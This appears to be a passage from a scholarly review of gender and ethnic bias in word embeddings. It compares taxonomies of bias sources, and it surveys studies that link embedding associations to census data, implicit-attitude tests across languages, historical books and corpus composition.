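Two of the 95 studies have word embeddings in their titles, and Nepomuceno and Petrillo classify both only as data bias. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski instead mention embeddings under algorithmic bias, as a case of amplification, although both schemes build partly on the list by Mehrabi and colleagues. Neither embedding study is among the 21 that tried to explain a bias, so the label "data bias" is probably not based on any test of where the bias came from.

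## How other taxonomies divide bias, and where they put word embeddings

The distinction between bias that a system takes from society and bias that the system introduces goes back at least to 1996, when Friedman and Nissenbaum described three kinds of bias in computer systems. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices. Technical bias arises from technical constraints. Emergent bias arises in use, for example when the users' values change after the design is complete.

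An embedding can have all three kinds of bias. If "nurse" lies near "she" because most nurses are women, or because writers assume they are, the bias is pre-existing. If the association is stronger than the text warrants because training compressed a large table of counts into short vectors, the excess is technical bias. If the nursing profession changes and a company keeps using a ten-year-old embedding, the mismatch is emergent bias.

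A lopsided corpus is harder to classify. If a corpus happened to include thousands of memoirs by women who nursed in wartime, the embedding of "nurse" would move closer to "she", regardless of how the word is used elsewhere. That cause does not quite fit under either social institutions or technical constraints. Later taxonomies have a separate category for bias that comes from the data.

### Seven sources and a pipeline

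*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) ties each source of bias to a step in building and using a model. It begins with two imagined colleagues, whose cases show that more data helps only when a shortage of data caused the problem. One trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds more records of women, and the model improves. The other trains a model to predict which job applicants are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier applicants, and finds that it favours men. He also adds more women to the data, but the model does not improve, because the ratings are a poor guide to who is qualified.

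Suresh and Guttag separate such cases by writing the whole process as a chain of functions. X stands for the features of interest and Y for the outcome to be predicted, both as they really are in a target population.

- The sampling function s selects the cases that enter the data.
- The functions r and t turn X and Y into recorded proxies, X′ and Y′. For example, t might turn "has committed a crime" into "has been arrested".
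- The learned function f predicts Y′ from X′.
- The function k computes a measure of quality for f on test data, which may come from a different source.
- The function h turns a prediction, together with outside information, into a decision. Often h is a person, such as a judge.

Their seven sources correspond to different parts of this chain, and each calls for a different repair.

| Source | Where it enters | What a repair would change |
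|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | X and Y in the whole population | The sampling, so that the data deliberately differ from the world |
| Representation bias | The choice of target population, or s | The sampling, so that the data match the population better |
| Measurement bias | r and t | The features and labels, or the way people record them |
| Aggregation bias | The form of f, which assumes one pattern for every group | The model, so that it allows for group differences, or the data it learns from |
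| Learning bias | The way training optimises f | The training objective or procedure |
| Evaluation bias | k and the test data | The metrics, the subgroups reported or the test set |
| Deployment bias | h | The help that users get in weighing a prediction against other information |

Word embeddings do not fit this pipeline exactly, since nobody labels the text. In SGNS, the closest match is to treat a word as X′, a neighbour within the window as Y′, and the table of vectors as f, because the dot products predict which neighbours are real. What X and Y stand for depends on what the embedding is meant to represent. If the aim is to represent how people write English, the text is itself what is being measured, and r and t have little to distort. If the aim is to represent who does which job, the text is only a proxy, and an uneven one, since writers tend to mention a nurse's gender when he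 is a man ("male nurse"). The same association can therefore be purely historical bias for one purpose and partly measurement bias for another.

Suresh and Guttag revised their taxonomy between 2019 and 2021. The 2019 version had six sources of bias, not including learning bias, and its example of historical bias was an image search for "CEO". It placed both historical and measurement bias in r and t. The 2021 version moves historical bias to X and Y, which is more consistent with the definition, since historical bias exists even if the measurement is perfect. In 2019 Suresh and Guttag expected little from changing the sampling. In 2021 they still thought it would be useless to collect more data of the same kind, but they added that deliberately over- or under-sampling some cases might counteract historical bias. For an embedding, this could mean adding enough text about male nurses to exceed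 their actual share of the profession.

Word embeddings replaced the image search as Suresh and Guttag's example of historical bias. They cite a study in which embeddings trained on text from a given decade reflected that decade's biases, and they mention that "nurse" is strongly associated with women and "engineer" with men. The study is good evidence that society's biases affect the vectors, but it does not rule out contributions from the choice of texts or from training. Suresh and Guttag do not say that it does, and they describe their categories as overlapping. Still, a reader who knows embeddings only from this example could easily conclude that historical bias fully explains the bias in them.

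The new category, learning bias, may be just as relevant. It covers modelling choices that amplify differences in performance, such as making models compact. A model with limited capacity keeps what it has learned about the most frequent features and does worse on rare ones. Embeddings are compact models too, and both SGNS and GloVe fit frequent word pairs more closely than rare ones. But Suresh and Guttag have in mind a model that makes more errors on some cases than on others, whereas WEAT and projection measure the strength of an association. An exaggerated link between "nurse" and "she" is a learning bias only if the term is broadened to count the exaggeration as a disparity.

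Deployment bias is harder to apply to word embeddings. Suresh and Guttag's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts have also used it to decide how long a sentence should be, which clearly departs from its intended use. Developers released most word embeddings for general use, so there is often no specific intended use to depart from.

### Embeddings as a separate source

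Language researchers divide the field differently, partly because they usually meet an embedding as a finished product. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, start with a system's predictions and work backwards. They define two signs of bias. An outcome disparity exists when the predictions for people with an attribute A, such as age or gender, are distributed differently from an ideal:

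Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

Y is the true outcome and Ŷ the predicted one. Q is the distribution that the model produces, P is the ideal distribution, and ≁ means "is not similar to". An error disparity exists when the predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. For example, developers used *Wall Street Journal* articles from the 1980s and 1990s to train many programs that label parts of speech. These programs tend to make more mistakes the less an author resembles the newspaper's writers.

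The definition of predictive bias comes from research on standardised tests, where the same test can be biased as a predictor of one thing and unbiased as a predictor of another. Word embeddings therefore have no predictive bias until someone uses them to predict something. A strong WEAT score would at most be a sign that those predictions might be biased.

The ideal distribution has to come from the researcher, and a lot depends on it. Suppose that a translation system has to choose a pronoun for each nurse and picks "she" 95 times out of 100. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the gap as twice the difference between the logarithms of the ideal and the predicted probability. If the ideal is the actual share of women among nurses, and that share is 90 per cent (an invented figure), the gap is

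2 × (log 0.90 − log 0.95) ≈ −0.11

If the ideal is an even split, the gap is

2 × (log 0.50 − log 0.95) ≈ −1.28

The system behaves the same way in both cases, but the measured bias is about twelve times larger in the second. Shah and colleagues recognise that people may disagree on an ideal, for moral as well as practical reasons. They suggest that researchers could then specify only a direction, such as a more even use of pronouns.

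They trace disparities to four origins:

- Label bias means that the labels in the training data are wrong in a way that depends on the group. Annotators looking for hate speech, for instance, make more mistakes on posts by Black people.
- Selection bias means that the people who produced the training data differ from those the system will serve.
- Overamplification means that the model exaggerates a difference in the data. In one set of image captions, 58 per cent of those about a person in a kitchen mentioned women, but standard models trained on the set predicted women 63 per cent of the time.
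- Semantic bias means that the embeddings the system uses contain unintended or undesirable associations.

Shah and colleagues list embeddings separately for two reasons. First, selection bias is about people, while semantic bias is about words in contexts. Even if women and men wrote equal shares of a corpus, they could still mention male doctors and female nurses more often than female doctors and male nurses. Second, developers often use a ready-made embedding without having the corpus or the resources to process it, so for them the bias begins with the vectors.

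The practical reason justifies listing embeddings in a guide for developers, but it does not identify a cause. An embedding is itself a trained model, with its own corpus and training objective, so something like selection bias and overamplification can occur in it before anyone downloads it. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' advice for correcting semantic bias, which is to retrain or adjust the embedding using the methods they give for the other origins, applied to gendered words instead of people.

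*Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021) keeps most of this scheme. Its sources are the data, the annotations, the input representations, the models and the research design. Word embeddings and the contextual vectors of large language models are both input representations. Hovy and Prabhumoye point out that a system can be biased even if its dataset is balanced and well labelled, because the embedding brings in associations from the text that someone else trained it on.

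They trace those associations back to society. An embedding is trained to predict words from their context, so it represents the world as writers describe it rather than as people would like it to be. This is close to what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. The two papers give much the same account of where bias in embeddings comes from, though they seem to disagree about what kind of bias it is.

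Hovy and Prabhumoye add research design to the earlier scheme as a source of bias. This addition accounts for the role of researchers, whom Mehrabi and colleagues' loop leaves out. Hovy and Prabhumoye's main example is the dominance of English. They doubt that the field would have relied so heavily on short sequences of words if it had developed around a language such as Finnish, in which each word takes many forms. The same doubt applies to a table with one vector for each form, and to the standard bias tests. Hovy and Prabhumoye recommend asking whether a finding would hold in another language. To ask this about "nurse" in Hungarian, a researcher would first have to find another way to pose the question, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' simpler axis runs from "she" to "he" and Hungarian has no such pair of pronouns.

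### Two standards documents

The most wide-ranging scheme comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its voluntary guidance, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes systemic, human, and statistical or computational bias. It argues that efforts to reduce bias have concentrated on datasets and algorithms and overlooked institutions and people.

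Systemic bias results from institutional practices that favour some groups over others, whether or not anyone intends it. Schwartz and colleagues also call it "historical bias". Human bias consists of systematic errors in the thinking of people who develop or use AI systems. It includes implicit bias, an unconscious belief or stereotype. Statistical and computational bias includes unrepresentative samples, poor proxies and amplification by a model.

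Suresh and Guttag's historical bias covers cases that the NIST scheme divides between systemic and human bias. A labour market that channels women into nursing is an example of systemic bias, while a novelist who makes every nurse a woman out of habit shows something more like implicit bias. Both put "she" near "nurse" in the corpus, and nobody can tell from the embedding which was responsible. The novelist also fits the NIST scheme poorly, because its discussion of human bias is mostly about people who build, operate or rely on AI systems, and the people who wrote a corpus usually did none of these things.

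"Inherited bias" is the most useful entry for a company that puts a ready-made embedding into a product. Schwartz and colleagues define it as bias that passes from one machine-learning system to another when the second uses the first one's output as input. It is nearly the same as semantic bias, and as the "resource bias" that Mehrabi and colleagues mention when discussing coreference resolution.

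The same name can also have two meanings. Schwartz and colleagues' glossary defines representation bias as the result of non-random sampling of subgroups, which is how Mehrabi and colleagues define sampling bias. Suresh and Guttag's definition of representation bias is broader, because it includes bias that can arise even from a perfect sample, if a group is so small that the model has little to learn from. Anyone who reports "representation bias" in an embedding should therefore say whose definition they are using.

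The standards documents also treat evaluation bias differently from Suresh and Guttag, who make it a separate stage. Schwartz and colleagues group it with representation and measurement bias, and ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on bias in AI, classes it under data. This makes sense for face recognition, where the fault is often in the collection of test photographs. A test such as WEAT, however, consists of lists of seed words and a formula. The seed words could count as data, but if the formula is sensitive to word frequency, the fault is in the measuring method. Suresh and Guttag's function k covers such a fault. The definition in the NIST glossary also covers it, since it mentions unsuitable metrics, but the grouping makes this hard to see.

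### One finding, several labels

Taxonomies of bias differ in what they call it when a word embedding places "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he".

| Taxonomy | Most likely label | Basis of the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Pre-existing bias | Cause |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Historical bias, on the arrow from user to data | Cause, and position in a feedback loop |
| Suresh and Guttag | Historical bias | Stage of the life cycle |
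| Shah and colleagues | Semantic bias | Component of the system |
| Hovy and Prabhumoye | Semantic bias, from input representations | Component of the system |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Historical bias, as part of systemic bias; inherited bias in a product that uses the embedding | Cause for the first label, route of transmission for the second |

Much of the apparent disagreement between taxonomies arises because some classify bias by its cause, some by the stage at which it enters and some by the component that contains it. These labels are compatible, since the same bias can originate in society, enter through the corpus and be present in the embedding.

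Calling an association "semantic bias" requires less evidence than calling it "historical bias." "Semantic bias" only gives the location, so finding an undesirable association in the vectors is enough to justify the label. "Historical bias" is a claim about how the association got there, which could be false. If the same association appeared after training on shuffled text, or disappeared when the researcher replaced "she" and "he" with other gendered words, society would be a poor explanation. The causal labels in the table are therefore only the most likely ones, based on what is known about nursing and about English texts in general. A measurement on one embedding does not confirm them.

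Which kind of label is more useful depends on who needs it. A developer who has only the finished vectors can test them, adjust them or choose a different table, and needs to know only the component to make these decisions. Someone who compiles a corpus or writes training software needs to know the cause, for the same reason as the two colleagues in Suresh and Guttag's example. Adding text by women would be a sensible response to a shortage of such text, but it might do nothing about a stereotype that women and men share.

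### Harmful in what way, and to whom

Knowing the source of a bias does not explain what is wrong with it. Blodgett and colleagues consider the frequent lack of such an explanation the main weakness of research on bias in language systems. Of the 146 papers they reviewed, 16 per cent gave only vague reasons for the work or none, and 32 per cent had no apparent ethical concern. Many of that 32 per cent were about system performance instead. Even papers with a clear motive often did not explain who would suffer from the bias, or how. For example, Brunet and colleagues warn that embeddings used in translation or hiring could perpetuate "problematic biases", but they do not describe what those biases would look like in practice or whom they would affect.

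Because authors leave this open, the same term can refer to very different things. Blodgett and colleagues mention three results that researchers have all presented as racial bias:

- In an embedding, names associated with African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones, compared with names associated with European Americans.
- Programs that judge the emotional tone of a sentence give different scores depending on which group's names appear in it.
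- Programs that detect abusive language rate tweets as more offensive if they contain features of African American English.

The embedding result is about how a system represents a group, while the result for tweets is about how a system treats what members of the group write. In the second case, a platform may remove their posts, or they may have to change how they write to avoid removal. Correcting the position of the names in an embedding would not necessarily help them.

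Some of this criticism does not apply to taxonomies. Blodgett and colleagues found that surveys and frameworks often identify who is harmed, and that they treat stereotyping as a harm in its own right. They also criticized researchers for looking for bias in too few places, a problem that a list of sources addresses. Nearly all the papers covered a system's predictions and many also covered datasets, but only a few covered the definition of the task, the instructions to annotators or the choice of metric. Anyone who worked through Suresh and Guttag's seven sources would at least have to consider the metric.

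Shah and colleagues partly answer the ethical question. The researcher must choose an application and an ideal distribution before their method can produce a number, which makes the value judgement visible. In the translation system example, a reader can see whether the researcher wanted pronouns to match the current workforce or to be evenly split, and can object. Blodgett and colleagues also ask researchers to justify their ideal, which Shah and colleagues' method doesn't require.

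The purpose of a study matters too. Blodgett and colleagues' review excludes work that uses language technology to measure prejudice in texts or in the world. For a historian studying how people wrote about nurses in the 1950s, an embedding that links "nurse" with "she" is working properly, and removing the link would destroy the evidence. The same vectors could do harm in a hiring program.

Suresh and Guttag's definition of historical bias already depends on a judgement of this kind, because it requires a harmful outcome. "Queen" lies near "she" for much the same reason as "nurse" does, but only "nurse" is a candidate for historical bias. The pipeline from s to h doesn't explain the difference. To apply the label, someone has to argue that associating nursing with women does harm, perhaps to men who want to become nurses, or to women to whom a job site advertises jobs for nurses but not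 for surgeons.

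## Historical bias: society's associations in the vectors

Historical bias reaches a word embedding in four steps. People hold certain jobs and opinions, writers mention some of this, certain words appear near one another, and training turns these co-occurrences into vectors. Each step can strengthen or weaken a pattern, so the proportions in an embedding may not match those in society, even if every sentence in the corpus is true.

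Suppose that nine out of ten nurses are women, and that a corpus has 1,000 passages about a nurse, each with one pronoun for the nurse. "She" then occurs 900 times and "he" 100 times. If 400 of the passages also contain a pronoun for a patient, half of them "she" and half "he", the totals become 1,100 and 300, and the ratio falls from 9 to about 3.7. If the two pronouns are equally common in the corpus as a whole, the PMI difference for "nurse" is log 3.7, or about 1.3, close to the 1.32 measured in Wikipedia. A workforce that was only 79 per cent female would produce the same ratio in a corpus with no mention of patients. Training uses only the totals, so nothing in the vectors distinguishes the two cases.

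Writers also choose when to mention gender. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) compared text with US labour statistics and found that writers mentioned gender more often for occupations with a higher share of women. The pattern was strongest in Reddit posts. The frequency of "male nurse" suggests instead that writers mention gender when it is surprising, as they would mention the colour of a blue banana. If the paper's finding holds generally, text contains more evidence about the gender of nurses than about the gender of carpenters, for reasons unrelated to how many of each there are.

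### Distributions and attitudes

Two kinds of social fact can enter the vectors this way. One is a distribution, such as the share of nurses who are women, which a researcher can check against employment statistics. The other is an attitude, such as finding some people's names more pleasant than others'. This attitude can be compared only with other people's attitudes, because no statistic about the people with those names could show that it is correct. Occupational stereotypes fall in between, since they are beliefs about a distribution and can be wrong.

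Caliskan and colleagues studied both kinds in the same GloVe vectors. For attitudes, they used WEAT to reproduce a range of results from the Implicit Association Test. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81.

The test for distributions was a variant called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, which gives each word its own score so that the scores can be compared with an outside statistic. Across 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women. Across 50 first names that both women and men have, they correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women. The result for names is especially clear evidence that an embedding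 can pick up a plain fact from text, because it is hard to see what prejudice would produce it.

Caliskan and colleagues called associations with flowers and insects morally neutral, those with race or gender problematic, and those with careers and first names "simply veridical". The last two groups overlap. The association between women and nursing accurately reflects employment, but it can also be a stereotype about who ought to be a nurse.

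### A century of census data

If society is the source of these associations, they should change when society does. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, tested this with nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American books and other texts. They also used the Google News vectors to represent the present. They scored each occupation by how much closer its vector lies to the average of a list of female words than to the average of a list of male words. For ethnic groups, they used lists of common surnames, so they left out Black Americans, whose surnames overlap too much with those of White Americans.

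They compared the scores with several outside measures. The last column gives r², the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for.

| Outside measure | What it tracks | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of each occupation, 2015 | Distribution | 0.50 |
| Hispanic share of each occupation, 2010 | Distribution | 0.28 |
| Asian share of each occupation, 2010 | Distribution | 0.07 |
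| Crowd workers' ratings of how gendered each occupation is | Stereotype | 0.66 |
| Ratings of 230 adjectives as typical of women or men, 1977 and 1990 | Stereotype | 0.095 or more |
| Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933 to 1969 | Stereotype | 0.15 |
| Change in those stereotypes between 1933 and 1969 | Stereotype | 0.47 |

The fit is good for women's occupations and poor for Asian workers' occupations, so it would be too simple to say that embeddings track the census. (An r² of 0.50 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* gives the correlation itself as 0.50, which understates the result.)

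The relationship with women's employment also held in every decade, though more weakly, with an r² sometimes as low as 0.12. On average, occupations were more strongly associated with men throughout the century, but this bias shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered them. A single formula for converting women's share of an occupation into a bias score worked almost as well across all decades as one adjusted for each decade. This consistency is better evidence of a social cause than a match in one year, because a chance pattern in one corpus would be unlikely to match census data for eighty years.

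Attitudes seem to have changed as well. Adjectives for competence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", have become slightly less associated with men since the 1960s, while those for physical appearance show no clear trend. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910 and "inhibited" and "passive" in 1990. Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into the rank of a single word, because embeddings are noisy.

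They also tested whether the vectors followed employment or people's beliefs about it. They used census figures to predict both the embedding scores and the crowd workers' ratings, and the errors in the two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.81. An occupation that crowd workers rated as more female than the census figures predicted was usually also more female in the embedding than predicted. The study's 2017 preprint, by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, put the ratings and the employment figures into one regression. The ratings still predicted the embedding scores, but the employment figures added nothing significant.

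This suggests that the vectors match stereotypes more closely than they match the labour market. The labour market may still matter, because people form their beliefs about nurses partly by meeting nurses. If employment shapes beliefs and beliefs shape text, a regression that includes beliefs will leave little for employment to explain. The crowd workers had also read English all their lives, so text may have influenced their ratings.

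Jiang (2025), in *The Cultural Devaluation of Feminized Work*, used 127 billion words of American English to build an embedding for each decade from 1900 to 2019. Women have entered many highly paid professions in large numbers, but most of these professions are still associated with men in the vectors. Jiang attributes this partly to women entering mainly at the lower levels, while the senior people who shape a profession's image are still mostly men. The occupations that became more associated with women in the text were mainly low- and middle-wage jobs that women had entered earlier, and these jobs lost prestige in the text as the association grew.

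Jiang mainly cautions researchers against using an occupation's actual share of women as a substitute for how people see it. Women made up about half of accountants in the 1980s, and survey respondents called the job gender-neutral, but people in laboratory experiments still linked it with men. The finding also limits Garg and colleagues' formula, which describes occupations on average. Its r² over all decades was only 0.24, so the image of some professions could be decades out of date. An estimate of how many lawyers are women could be badly wrong if it were based on an embedding.

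### Across languages

Another way to test for a social cause is to compare societies at the same time. In *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) used Implicit Association Test results from about 657,000 people in 39 countries to measure how strongly people associated men with careers and women with family. They then measured the same association in embeddings trained on Wikipedia or on film and television subtitles in each country's main language.

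Speakers of languages with stronger associations in their vectors tended to have stronger implicit associations. The correlation was 0.48 for Wikipedia, with 25 languages, and 0.50 for subtitles, with 20. People's explicit answers to a question about the same association did not correlate significantly with the vectors from either source. For subtitles, the correlation with explicit answers was −0.08, clearly lower than 0.50. For Wikipedia it was 0.34, which is too close to 0.48 to show a real difference with so few languages.

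These results are mainly evidence about attitudes. Lewis and Lupyan also compared the associations with one distribution, the share of women among graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Languages with stronger associations in subtitles had a lower share of women among these graduates, with a correlation of −0.55, but in Wikipedia the correlation was only −0.19 and not significant. Because the result depends so much on the corpus, it is weak evidence about which subjects women and men study.

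The 25 languages are also not all independent cases, because some, such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, share much of their history. Lewis and Lupyan partly avoided this problem by comparing British and American English. They took 31 pairs of concepts, such as rich and poor or team and individual, and used each dialect's embedding to predict which country's speakers would have the stronger association. The predictions were right more often than expected by chance, but the correlation was only about 0.3.

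Historical bias is usually described as running from society to text, but the influence may also run the other way, because people learn about society by reading and listening. A child who has never met a philosopher can still learn from stories that philosophers are men. Lewis and Lupyan looked for evidence of this in job titles, because titles such as "waiter" and "waitress" change slowly and don't depend on a particular writer's views. Speakers of languages with more gender-specific titles had stronger implicit associations (a correlation of 0.57). According to Carnegie Mellon University, Lupyan took the persistence of the results under various controls to suggest that language has a causal influence. In the paper, Lewis and Lupyan are more cautious and write that correlations cannot settle the question. A third factor could affect both language and attitudes. For instance, countries with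 older populations had stronger implicit associations, even after adjusting for each participant's own age.

Job titles also affect the vectors directly. "Secretary" is more gendered in Italian than in English because Italian has separate words for women and men. Part of the difference between two languages' embeddings may therefore come from how the languages form words, not from what their speakers believe. Grammar may have a similar effect. The Psychologist describes a study in which male words were more closely associated than female words with "competent" and "confident" in languages with grammatical gender, but not in genderless languages. Lewis and Lupyan found no reliable difference in implicit associations between speakers of the two kinds of language. The studies measured different stereotypes, so they do not contradict each other, but together they are a reason not to treat a language's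 vectors as a direct measure of its speakers' attitudes.

The largest comparison, *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries*, applied WEAT to 82 Wikipedia corpora and 75 from a web crawl, each in a different language. The stereotypes were stronger in richer countries. In Lewis and Lupyan's data, the association also increased with national income. But any such comparison has to allow for the amount of text, because the languages of rich countries tend to have more of it online. A small corpus produces noisier vectors, which can lower a WEAT score even if the stereotypes are just as strong.

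### Two centuries of books

Many attitudes have no long-running surveys, so researchers have used books. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, analysed embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 1999, trained on 850 billion words from Google Books. For each of 14 groups, they ranked about 600 character traits by how much closer each trait was to that group than to a comparison group, without choosing in advance which stereotypes to test. They then looked up how positive or negative people today consider the top ten traits.

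On average, only 34 per cent of a group's top ten traits were still in its top ten a decade later. The tone of the traits changed much less, with no significant trend for nine of the 14 groups. For example, the top traits for Black people included "lonely" in 1800 and "untidy" in 1950, both negative. Some of the turnover is probably noise, because small errors can easily reorder the top of a long list. Across the full list of traits, the average correlation between scores was 0.82 for neighbouring decades and still 0.52 between 1800 and 1990.

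Survey results differ from the word associations found in books. In 1933, 75 per cent of Princeton students surveyed chose "lazy" as typical of Black Americans, compared with 11 per cent between 2000 and 2007. Charlesworth and colleagues think the difference may arise because people avoid survey answers that sound prejudiced, while word associations in books reveal attitudes less directly.

Books are imperfect evidence of attitudes. "Slave" is among the words consistently close to terms for Black people, but a modern history that condemns slavery would produce that association just as a defence of it would. People today may also misjudge older words when rating them. The Google Books collection covers an estimated 4 to 6 per cent of all published books, and its mix of authors and genres is unbalanced. Charlesworth and colleagues found similar results in a smaller corpus with balanced genres,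 so genre imbalance probably doesn't explain the results. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* also found that what twentieth-century books associate with dozens of stigmatised groups was, on average, persistently negative.

It is also unclear which attitude a WEAT score measures. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019) argue in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* that it mixes what writers openly say about a group with associations they may not be aware of. (Greenwald co-developed the Implicit Association Test.) To separate the two, they collected sentences that name a group directly and sentences that mention a typical example of it, such as a common first name, and used software to rate the tone of each. In English Wikipedia, sentences that named the groups were more favourable to African Americans, but sentences with personal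 names were more favourable to European Americans.

If this is right, a single score could combine two opposite attitudes. But the names themselves can affect how software rates tone, so the software may have produced some of the difference.

### Testing the definition

The definition of historical bias requires perfect sampling and measurement. No corpus meets this condition, and it is unclear what a perfect sample of English would be. The studies therefore measure a mixture of historical bias and the effects of imperfect sampling and measurement, and show that part of this mixture correlates with some feature of society.

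Even a very high correlation with the census doesn't rule out other sources of bias. For example, an embedding's occupation scores might at first match the census perfectly. If the choice of texts then moved every occupation towards "he" by the same amount, and training doubled every score, the correlation would still be perfect, even though these two sources had biased the scores.

Garg and colleagues' data offer a partial check, because a shift of the first kind would make an occupation with equal numbers of women and men lean towards men. Such occupations had only a small lean in the Google News vectors, but they leaned towards men in every decade of the historical embeddings. The extra lean could come from a habit of treating workers as male by default, which would be historical bias, from a shortage of books by and about women, or from an effect of word frequency on the scores. Census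 data can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Doubling is even harder to detect, because nobody knows how far apart "nurse" and "he" should be when nine out of ten nurses are women.

Repeating a study with different texts and methods narrows the possible explanations for its results. Garg and colleagues got similar results with a second training method on the same books. Charlesworth and colleagues (2021) found gender stereotypes in every corpus they examined, although the corpora differed in period, format and the age of the people they came from. Unrelated accidents of selection are unlikely to all produce the same stereotypes, so society is the best explanation for them. These studies do not show how much of any particular score comes from society.

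### Whether an accurate reflection is a bias

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls associations such as the one between women and homemaking "imprints of historical bias". One objection is that the algorithm has only learned what the world is like, so if most nurses are women, an embedding that places "nurse" near "she" is accurate.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, give two replies. The first is that text often does not reflect the world accurately. People write about heads more often than kidneys, but that does not mean there are more heads. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak add that corpora greatly exaggerate how unevenly women and men are distributed across occupations, but this is doubtful as a general rule. The Wikipedia ratio for "nurse" is what one would expect if about 79 per cent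 of nurses were women, so if the true figure is nine in ten, the text understates the imbalance. Still, an error in either direction weakens the objection, and Jiang's professions are a clear case of text being wrong about the present.

Their second reply is that people create the language the algorithm learns from, and now do so partly with language software, so a program that repeats a pattern may help to preserve it. Arvind Narayanan, one of the developers of WEAT, similarly warned in the University of Bath's *Biased bots* that AI systems may perpetuate patterns that society is trying to leave behind. Whether this happens depends on how people use the vectors. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak accept that a researcher who wants to diagnose unfairness should let the model learn it in full.

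The objection is strongest for distributions and mostly fails for attitudes, because no fact about African Americans would make it accurate to place their names near unpleasant words. Such vectors are accurate only as a record of how people write. Someone can accept that the record is correct and still object to a product that uses them.

Even when an association accurately reflects a real distribution, whether a program should use it depends on the task. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan advises against trying to sanitise language, and proposes that developers treat biases as part of it and decide explicitly which ones are acceptable for a given purpose. The share of women among nurses helps a program guess a missing pronoun in an old newspaper. But a program that ranks applicants for a nursing job would be applying that average to individuals, and the fact that nine out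 of ten nurses are women is not evidence that a particular man would be bad at the job.

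## Bias from the choice and preparation of texts

A corpus can differ from the society it is taken to represent because some groups write far more than others, and writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Whoever compiles the corpus also discards much of the text before training.

### Who writes, and who appears in the text

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a corpus of 365 million English documents from an April 2019 web crawl. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3 per cent of pages were hosted in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 per cent as many. Server location is a crude guide to where authors live, because a newspaper in Lagos can rent space in an American data centre, but such errors would have to be enormous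 to explain the gap of more than 3,000 to one between the United States and Nigeria.

A word's vector reflects the contexts most common in the corpus. If Americans wrote nine tenths of it, "football" would lie near "quarterback", and the British sense would barely affect the vector. Similarly, if outsiders write about an ethnic group more often than its members do, the vector for the group's name mostly reflects how outsiders use it.

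Shah and colleagues' point about doctors and nurses shows that who writes a text is a separate matter from whom it describes, so balancing a corpus by author might not change its associations.

*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) argues that training on corpora that more accurately represent the target variety of a language can generally reduce social bias. This requires choosing a target, since the Google News corpus may be a fair sample of journalism but a poor sample of English. A more accurate sample also helps only with bias that comes from missing text. If hostile remarks about a group are common in the target variety, an accurate sample will include them.

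Even text that seems to be written by members of a group may not be. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 corpora used to train language models for African American English, which they call African American Language. In most of the corpora, a classifier assigned between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents to the dialect. Three native speakers then judged a sample from C4. They thought 51 per cent of the texts in which they recognised features of the dialect were probably not by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media, so an embedding trained on such text would learn some of the dialect's words from advertisements.

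### What writers leave out

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), use "reporting bias" for the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, motorcycle crashes outnumbered plane crashes by about 1,200 to one, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

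Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. People rarely mention that a man has two legs, for example. They also write about what matters to them, whether or not it is surprising. What they leave out varies by genre, such as between sports and business pages, so the choice of sources for a corpus also determines what it omits.

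Reporting bias is not among Mehrabi and colleagues' 19 types. It fits best under measurement bias if the embedding is meant to represent the world and not just how people write.

Reporting bias about gender is strong in phrases such as "male nurse" but weaker in pronouns. Someone who writes "the nurse took off her gloves" reveals the nurse's gender without making a point of it. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for knowledge in sentences where writers take a fact for granted, as "Both my legs hurt" does with the fact that people have two legs. Scores based on "she" and "he" should therefore be less affected by reporting bias than counts of "male nurse" and "female nurse", but some bias remains because writers still choose which nurses to write about.

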